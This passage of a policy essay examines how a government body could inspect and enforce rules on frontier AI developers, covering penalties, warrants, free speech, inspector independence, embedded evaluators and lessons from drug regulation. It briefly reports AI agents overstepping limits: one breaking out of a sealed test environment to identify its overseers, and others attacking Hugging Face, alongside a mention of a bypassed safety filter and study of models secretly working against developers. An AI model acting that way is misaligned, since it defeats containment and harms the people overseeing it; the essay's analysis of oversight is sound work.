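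Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can run even some of the deeper tests through a controlled interface, without the company handing over the weights. The company can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the files they need, and log everything they open. Inspectors can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on site. Cryptographic tools could also let an outsider check a fact about a model without seeing the model, but they aren't yet efficient enough to rely on at scale.

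The inspectors' own computers need similar protection. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment in which it placed an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed part of its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A body with access to several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target for a hostile state. A government should therefore let outside specialists try to break into the inspectors' systems before it compels companies to give them access.

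## How could the body make developers comply?

A body may be unable to stop a danger it finds, as UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra showed. In its analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" and penalties for violations the "consequence layer". The blueprint says least about these penalties, although its other duties depend on them.

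A government can also have the power to stop a model without being well placed to judge it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the evidence behind the order came from one of Anthropic's business partners, reportedly Amazon, and Anthropic disputed what that evidence showed.

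### From publicity to a ban on sales

Suppose inspectors have found both of Osprey's March scores and the open internet connection, and Northgate insists that its second test was the right one. The body's mildest option is to publish its findings. This takes few resources, and customers, investors and staff may then put pressure on the company. But if the body reports that Osprey is unusually good at hacking, criminals also learn which model to steal, and the report might even attract some customers.

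A corrective order, such as one to seal the network by Friday, works well when everyone knows how to fix the problem, but ignoring it must carry a penalty. The penalty is usually a fine, either a single sum or one that grows each day until the company complies.

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, so the manager who ordered the narrower test may lose nothing. Under personal liability, an executive could face a fine, a ban from running a frontier developer or, for deliberate deception, prison. Northgate could reimburse the fine, but the executive would still have to serve any prison sentence. However, frightened staff may stop writing down their doubts, and inspectors need those records. Personal liability is therefore better suited to lying to inspectors than to honest misjudgements about risk.

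An emergency stop order lets the body halt Osprey before anyone has proved that Northgate broke a rule. Finally, the body could bar Northgate from selling any of its models until it cooperates, much as American drug law keeps out products from firms that refuse inspection. That would hurt customers who rely on Northgate's safe models and would not directly affect a model the company uses only internally. This order of severity is only approximate, since a two-day stop order may cost a company far less than a large fine.

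### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the body detects and punishes a violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Northgate would gain $500 million by releasing Osprey without some required repairs, and has a 25% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $2 billion. If the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's does, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay at most $600 million. The expected fine is only $150 million, so Northgate gains $350 million on average by breaking the rule.

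More inspections would help, but not enough. Even if four visits raised the chance of detection to 76%, the expected fine would be only $456 million. With that cap, the chance of detection would have to be above 83% to deter the violation. Legislators could instead set the fine at five times the company's gain, which would deter violations of any size at a 25% chance of detection. But that would require estimating how much Northgate gained by reaching the market three months before a rival.

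Raising *F* can also lower *p*, because a company that faces a $2 billion fine has more reason to hide the evidence.

In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) accepts the basic insight behind the formula but considers the formula crude. People also obey rules because they think they should, or because officials have treated them fairly. Executives may care more about their reputation, and about prison, than about a fine that shareholders will pay. The formula leaves out these motives, so it mostly underestimates how likely compliance is. However, no penalty can deter a violation that the company doesn't know about. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a bigger fine would have helped only by giving it a reason to monitor them better.

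### When to escalate

In 1992, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out responsive regulation, an influential theory of when to use these powers. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the company does not cooperate, and relaxes them once it does. They pictured the measures as a pyramid, with most cases settled by persuasion at the base and very few reaching the top.

One argument for this approach is that companies differ. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. A regulator that treats every firm like the 5% wastes money and offends people who would have cooperated. This is a particular concern for an AI inspector, because Northgate's engineers are more likely to explain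 what happened to someone who does not start by threatening to prosecute them.

Another argument favors giving the body a range of penalties rather than a single drastic one. If it could only ban Osprey, it would hardly do so over an incident report that arrived two days late, and Northgate would know that. A body that also has smaller penalties can respond to small violations, and developers are more likely to believe it when it threatens a large penalty.

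Regulators have found gradual escalation difficult in many respects, as Mascini (2013) notes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* It is especially risky for frontier AI because it takes time. If inspectors start with a friendly request in mid-April and allow three weeks for each of four steps, they reach the stop order in July, after Osprey's release. Northgate could delay the order that long by letting each deadline run out. The theory also works best when the company and the regulator will keep dealing with each other, whereas publishing a model's weights is a single decision that nobody can reverse. The body should therefore escalate gradually over a late report or a weak policy, but be able to begin with a stop order when the harm would be permanent.

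### Details that decide whether a power binds

When a law lets a body block dangerous models, the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released. Suppose the best estimate is a 30% chance that Osprey, if released now, would lead to a $10 billion cyberattack. A month of repairs would remove the risk and cost $100 million. Northgate can release Osprey now if the government must show that the attack is more likely than not, but has to wait if Northgate must show that Osprey is safe.

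Waiting is clearly better on these figures, because the expected damage is $3 billion. Delay would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were just over 1%. That is a good reason not to require the government to prove that harm is probable. But a body that could block any model with a 1% chance of causing serious harm could block almost every frontier model. The calculation also leaves out the good Osprey might do during that month, such as by finding software flaws that defenders could repair. A sensible compromise is to require only reasonable grounds for a short order and stronger evidence for each extension, roughly as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does.

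**Deadlines** can matter just as much. Suppose the body can evaluate four models in 60 days, and developers submit six at once. If silence counts as approval, as in OpenAI's blueprint, two models are released untested. Developers would also have a reason to submit their riskiest models when the body is busiest. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed body can delay harmless models indefinitely. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-limited extension instead, and here another 30 days would be enough to test the remaining two. The law should also pause the deadline while a developer is withholding access, or Northgate could use up the time by answering questions slowly.

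The June dispute shows why the law should specify what evidence a court will need. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said someone had bypassed the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Inspectors could have repeated the demonstration on Fable 5 and a rival model, and given a court both results. The law should also specify, as the FRONTIER bill does, whether help available elsewhere counts as a danger.

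Finally, a power over "release" does not cover **internal deployment**. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company as a whole instead of particular models. A law might cover all the activities, including internal ones, of any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. They argue that if dangerous properties arise, they are likely to do so during training. Stopping internal use also requires repeat visits, because only Northgate's staff will know if it keeps using a banned model, whereas customers will notice if it keeps selling one.

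### Warrants and surprise visits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a law that let safety inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant. The Court held that inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused entry. They could get one without showing that they suspected a violation, as long as they had chosen the workplace under reasonable standards. A published plan to visit every frontier developer twice a year would probably meet those standards.

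The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about car junkyards, it allowed inspections without a warrant on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest, and the rules must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception look narrow by counting only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Los Angeles police could demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down this power because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker first. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought a quick look at a register was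 reasonable because hotels would be less likely to keep honest records without spot checks. The majority worried that police could use the power to harass owners. That worry applies to AI too, because officials may be in a political dispute with a developer they want to inspect.

Supporters of inspection could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list of closely regulated industries because it is dangerous. Its newness need not disqualify it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of stone quarries because their regulation was pervasive and regular, even though it had no long history. But AI has no comparable federal scheme yet, and business groups are fighting to keep the exception to the warrant requirement narrow. In *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, the Pacific Legal Foundation complains that lower courts have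 stretched the exception to industries that are not inherently dangerous.

Congress might try to avoid the issue by making consent to searches a condition of a licence, but that is also risky. In 2024 a federal appeals court revived a claim that an animal-licensing law unconstitutionally required licensees to give up their Fourth Amendment rights, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center.

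The need for a warrant should not be a serious obstacle. A judge can issue one without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. The Court also expected most businesses to consent without one. In *Patel* it said that police who feared tampering could guard a register until a hearing. Northgate could delete its logs in seconds, so an AI law would also need to make developers preserve records from the moment inspectors ask for them.

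Customers' conversations with a model need more protection than a company's own test logs. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) raises privacy and free-speech concerns about governments getting users' data through the companies that supply computing power. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by accessing customers' conversations only when they had a specific reason and a separate warrant.

### Does licensing a model restrict speech?

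The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of "prior restraint", or stopping people from speaking until an official approves. Critics say that licensing AI models is a form of prior restraint, because people use models to write and to learn. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, from the blog speechmap, applies the argument to Fable 5, which returned to the market with new safety filters after private talks with the Commerce Department. The department had reviewed how strict the filters were, but the public never saw a standard.

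Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine and engineers do not use them to discuss ideas. It probably does protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model and the text that people produce with it. In the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein successfully challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. But Mark and Scher point out that the case is not binding precedent and that it concerned code used to communicate academic ideas.

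Even if releasing a model counts as speech, they expect that licensing could survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to act quickly, go to court and bear the burden of proof. If judges applied the same rules to AI, the body could not delay Osprey's release by failing to answer, and Northgate would not have to prove that Osprey was safe. The courts' view of the free-speech question could therefore determine who bears the burden of proof and what happens when a deadline passes, even if Congress preferred different rules.

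Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The free-speech objection is weak against a body that tests whether a model can hack into a power station, but much stronger against one that judges the political content of a model's answers. A law that limited the body to a few specified dangers would be easier to defend in court and harder for officials to misuse.

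### Would a government stop a company it needs?

Suppose the army uses Northgate's Osprey for planning, hospitals depend on it, and millions of pensions hold the company's shares. Sceptics doubt that any minister would then sign a stop order. If they are right, Northgate could ignore the body's warnings, because it would not expect the government to act on them.

The best test so far came in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials first asked Anthropic to pause its latest models, without success. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those it employed. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for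 everyone. The department let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

So a government will sometimes stop a leading developer's best product, and the developer will obey. But the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic and declared it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. It asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. Both sides also wanted a quick settlement, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government will block a product for a few weeks when it is already quarrelling with the developer, but much weaker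 evidence that it would block a favoured company's product, or keep a ban in place for a year while a danger is fixed.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it most likely relied on a 2018 export law, under which the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order. The department went from a request to a near-total ban because it had few options in between, and Just Security adds that, without broader safety rules, it may have no alternative to one-off private directives.

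A government is more likely to use a stop order that does less collateral damage. The body could block Osprey's use for hacking tasks, or halt new sales while hospitals moved to an older model. That works only if Northgate can separate its users and restore the older model quickly. Inspectors could check both abilities long before an emergency. An order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not sort its users.

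Congress could also require a minister who rejects the inspectors' recommendation to give written reasons within a few days, and to publish any part of them that would not help an attacker. The minister could still protect a favoured company, but would have to defend the decision in public.

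## Could it hire the experts it needs and stay independent?

A minister who overrules the inspectors may be protecting a favoured company or may doubt that the inspectors understood the model. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. A public body could hire some of them, but they would be judging former colleagues and possible future employers. It could instead hire people without such ties, but they might not know what to look for.

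### Pay and numbers

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the pay of arms inspectors with that of the people an AI inspectorate would need. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control agencies recruit from fields with few private employers, whereas an AI inspector could always leave for a developer. The chemical weapons body also requires its inspectors to leave after seven years, and it already loses expertise as a result.

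The total cost of competitive pay would be small for a government. Paying 150 specialists $600,000 each would cost $90 million a year, slightly less than the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised for CAISI. The size of each salary is the harder problem, because $600,000 is more than twice what a US cabinet secretary earns and the general federal pay scale stops at around $200,000. Congress could let an AI body set its own higher pay, as it has for banking regulators, but legislators would have to defend the salaries to voters.

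Existing bodies have managed with less. UK AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. CAISI is much smaller, and Congress gave its predecessor only $10 million in 2024. The EU's AI Office began with €46.5 million and had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some were lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI.

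Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Its early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI. The institute could also offer them work on unreleased models, which few employers outside the industry can. So when the White House asked developers to withhold models in September, it probably threatened the institute's recruitment as well as its testing.

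Keeping specialists is a separate problem from hiring them. If they stay for four years on average, a body with 100 of them must replace 25 a year. Some of those who leave will go to the companies they used to test. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

AI tools can make a small staff more productive. Narayan reports that in two British government pilots, AI helped find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Inspectors could use AI to search Northgate's logs for signs that an agent had left its network. But they couldn't test whether a manager had a good reason to order a narrower evaluation, as engineers can usually test a suspected software flaw. Developers also use AI to run more experiments, so inspectors will have more records to search. The tools therefore mainly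 reduce the number of people needed to read records, and the body will still need experts to decide what to look for.

### How regulators come to serve an industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because a few companies care intensely about each rule while most of the public barely notices it. Capture can happen without bribery if officials hear the industry's arguments every day and rarely hear anyone else's.

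The body could lose its independence through the "revolving door", in which staff move between the regulator and the industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. That suggests banks wanted people who knew strict rules well, and were not mainly rewarding leniency.

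The difference may be that a bank regulator can build a reputation through public enforcement, while few outsiders notice one generous patent decision. AI inspection would be closer to patent examination, since much of the evidence is secret. An inspector might also have only about five possible employers to impress.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former inspectors cannot work for a company they inspected. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for auditors moving in either direction. A long period would discourage recruits, who would be giving up the best-paid jobs in their field. The body could pay former inspectors during this period. If 25 people left each year and each received $300,000, the payments would cost $7.5 million a year, which is cheap if it removes a reason to treat a developer leniently.

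Inspectors can also lose their independence by relying on the company for information. An inspector who sees only the tests Northgate chose to run will tend to adopt Northgate's view of which risks matter.

Funding can also give companies influence. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it regulated, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15% of its revenue before failing in 2008. A bank could switch to a different regulator by changing its charter, and the office would lose its fees. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work, and nuclear plant owners pay for most of their regulator's budget, but a plant owner can't choose another regulator. An AI body could safely take developers' money if a legislature fixed the amount and the developers had no say in how the body spent it.

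### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each site has at least two, who normally stay no more than seven years so that they don't become too close to the operator. They can walk into the control room any day and ask about small changes that nobody would put in a report.

Resident inspectors do not catch everything. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. The NRC had resident inspectors there, but its inspections had produced incomplete information about the plant's condition. NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, then let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general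 concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay. Rotating the inspectors would not have prevented the delay, because more senior officials made the decision.

Large American banks have resident examiners too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency normally replaces the head of each large-bank team after five years, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. Yet dozens of examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 while a group of traders in London lost about $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had been slow to press for it. David Beim, a finance professor who studied the New York Federal Reserve in 2009, found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks and looked for consensus before acting.

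Resident inspectors would still suit frontier AI well, because much of the danger arises between formal tests. A resident at Northgate in March might have heard engineers arguing about Osprey's first hacking score on the day it came in. If the body placed eight residents at each of five developers, it would need only 40, supported by a central laboratory.

Deciding how often to rotate resident inspectors is harder than in nuclear power. If an inspector needs six months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only a tenth of a five-year one. But a frontier developer is also the inspector's most likely future employer, so long postings are riskier than at a power plant. Postings of about three years, with one person leaving at a time, would keep some knowledge on site. Staff at the central laboratory, who have no daily contact with Northgate's engineers,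 should review the residents' conclusions.

### Delegating the work to the company

A regulator short of experts can let a company's own experts do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises selected Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. The FAA has delegated work in some form for decades, and flying has become very safe in that time. But delegation also made it hard for the agency to notice the problems with the 737 MAX.

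Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It was first designed to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, where a false reading from one sensor could set it off. The FAA had by then delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know about the change and removed MCAS from its training report. MCAS then contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group about the system.

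The delegates were in a difficult position, because Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 delegates. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegate and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the delegates' work.

Delegation would work less well for frontier AI than for aviation. An airliner's design is largely fixed once the FAA approves it, but a developer may change a model every few weeks, so changes like the one to MCAS would be routine. Aviation also has detailed technical standards that a delegate can apply, while AI developers still write most of their own. The body could reasonably let Northgate's staff confirm simple facts, such as which employees have access to the weights, if inspectors checked a sample. The body should not let them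 decide whether a change to Osprey is important enough to report.

### Private verifiers and who pays them

Several proposals would rely on private evaluators, partly to avoid government pay scales. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification that draws expertise out of the companies. That could well increase the number of experts outside the developers, but the developers would be the customers, and the history of credit ratings shows the risk of letting a company choose and pay its reviewer.

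Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge the mortgage securities the banks wanted to sell. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The agencies' models were also poor, so conflicts of interest don't explain every bad rating.

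There is much cleaner evidence from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial there with 473 plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
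- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants cut their pollution in response, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Because the researchers made the changes together, the trial can't reliably show how much each contributed.

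The trial is strong evidence that private auditors can do honest work if someone else chooses, pays and checks them, but it transfers only partly to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney, and a government laboratory could repeat a verifier's hacking tests or check Northgate's network. If it repeated a random fifth of the results, a verifier who falsified five of them would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). But no second measurement can settle whether Osprey's benefits outweigh its risks, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would ask verifiers to judge. Random assignment also works less well with only a handful of developers and evaluators, because the same ones will soon have to deal with each other again.

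### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers began to accept evaluators on their premises in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such terms, Northgate could keep an engineer's account of the second hacking test out of the report, although the evaluator could say that Northgate had refused to confirm something.

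Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also doubts the independence of another of the four, Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Evaluators have proposed conditions for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment must not depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve members share staff and donors with the AI industry. He asks how people would feel if charities financed by oil investors funded an oil company's evaluator.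 In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he adds that the Forum's detailed rules do not cover recent employment or pending job offers, and cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access.

Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that anyone softened a finding. A small field is bound to have many connections, and excluding everyone who ever worked for a developer would exclude much of the expertise. But his objection about future access is hard to answer while the developer decides whom to invite back.

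California may take that decision away from developers. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they could add to a patchwork of standards. In November, the state's advisers went further and recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

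On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the Assure Act, or AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, which the FRONTIER Act's revenue test would miss. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, and report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

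Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the California Department of Justice co-sponsors the bill and the Assembly's Speaker is a co-author. The bill's most important feature for independence is that the state assigns evaluators, so an evaluator who criticises Northgate would not need Northgate's permission to return. The Gujarat results suggest that California should also pay evaluators from a common fund and recheck some of their work. Assignment alone would not stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at Northgate. The federal SAFE AI Act would instead use government evaluators, who would have no clients to please but would earn government pay and face political pressure.

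### Does the government only need to verify?

Even a well-paid and independent staff may struggle to keep up with AI development. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspectors can still largely use procedures from 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Supporters of inspection often reply that checking a developer's work takes much less skill than doing it. An accountant can find a fraud without being able to run the business, and a competent network engineer can check whether Osprey's network is open to the internet without knowing how to train a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this idea by proposing that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove.

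The reply holds for much of an inspection, but verification fails when a claim depends on a bad assumption. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. An official who checked only the calculations could have found them correct. The official would have needed to know how pilots behave when several alarms go off at once to question the assumption.

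It also fails when the company has made no claim about the danger. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had not understood what its agents' message board meant, so it could hardly have made a claim about it for inspectors to check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to provide embedded evaluators, but the dates support the argument.

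Finally, some claims are as hard to check as to establish. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt to subvert its developers. There is no standard test for that, so the evaluators have to do original research. A public body could train generalists to check networks, records and access rights, but it would also need some people who can invent new tests, and developers will pay the most to hire them.

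## What does drug regulation show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has most of the powers an AI inspectorate would need. It can demand records, enter factories, and keep a medicine off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe and works. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested treating advanced AI models "just like an FDA drug". *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval in October. Of the bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act comes closest to FDA-style approval.

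### How the FDA got its powers

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children.

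The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to act.

A stronger drug law had stalled in Congress, and the deaths led Congress to pass it. The 1938 Act required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. OpenAI's blueprint would treat a missed CAISI deadline similarly.

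In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, reviewed the application. She thought the clinical evidence was insufficient and kept asking for more, despite heavy pressure from the company. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and thousands of children were eventually affected. Kelsey did not need to know how to develop a sedative to notice that the company had little data on long-term toxicity, and she had the power to make it wait.

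While Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, Merrell distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge. The agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States linked to the drug, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The 1938 rule covered sales, which left a gap for distribution before approval. An AI law that applied only once a model was released would leave a similar gap for internal deployment.

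In 1962 Congress tightened control over drug trials and required researchers to get informed consent from most participants. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's decision before selling it. The FDA also had to inspect drug factories regularly.

### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a compound on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for human trials, which can begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. Phase I trials look for toxicity and a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase III trials typically involve hundreds or thousands of patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits its results and manufacturing data, and FDA reviewers weigh the drug's benefits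 against its risks. A standard review takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application, and a priority review takes about six.

A drug company and the FDA normally agree in advance on what a trial will measure. This practice would be valuable for AI. If Northgate had agreed on its hacking test with a regulator before anyone ran it, a manager could not have replaced it with a narrower one after seeing Osprey's first score. A phased approach would also have let a few engineers use Osprey on a sealed network before several hundred used it on an open one.

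*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this system "approval regulation", which combines compulsory testing with a veto. Companies run the tests the regulator requires because they cannot sell the product otherwise. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a successful company wants the regulator to trust it next time. A frontier developer that releases several models a year would have at least as much reason to want that trust.

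### Inspecting the factories

A good drug can become dangerous if a factory makes it badly. Before approving a drug, the FDA may visit the plant to check that it can make the drug as described and that its records match the application. Inspectors return after approval, more often to plants that the agency considers risky.

Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner of the plant that makes it delays, limits or refuses an inspection. Nobody may then lawfully sell the drug, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The threat of losing the whole American market for a product deters companies from refusing inspection much better than a fine.

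Most plants that supply the American drug market are abroad, where the FDA cannot force entry. But it can put a plant's products on an import alert, under which border officials detain them automatically. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) explains that a failed inspection can be enough to trigger an alert.

FDA inspections have been weaker abroad. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that the FDA often gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, while it usually arrived at American plants unannounced. The FDA also sometimes relied on translators supplied by the company. In 2014 it began trying inspections in India with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of the most serious findings then rose by almost 60%. Northgate could tidy up its logs faster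 than a factory could its production line, so unannounced inspections matter at least as much for AI.

### Lost drugs and late drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the harm done by the 1962 amendments. He reported that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier data to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for the shortfall. He also found little evidence that patients were wasting less money on useless drugs. He estimated that, overall, the amendments had harmed consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

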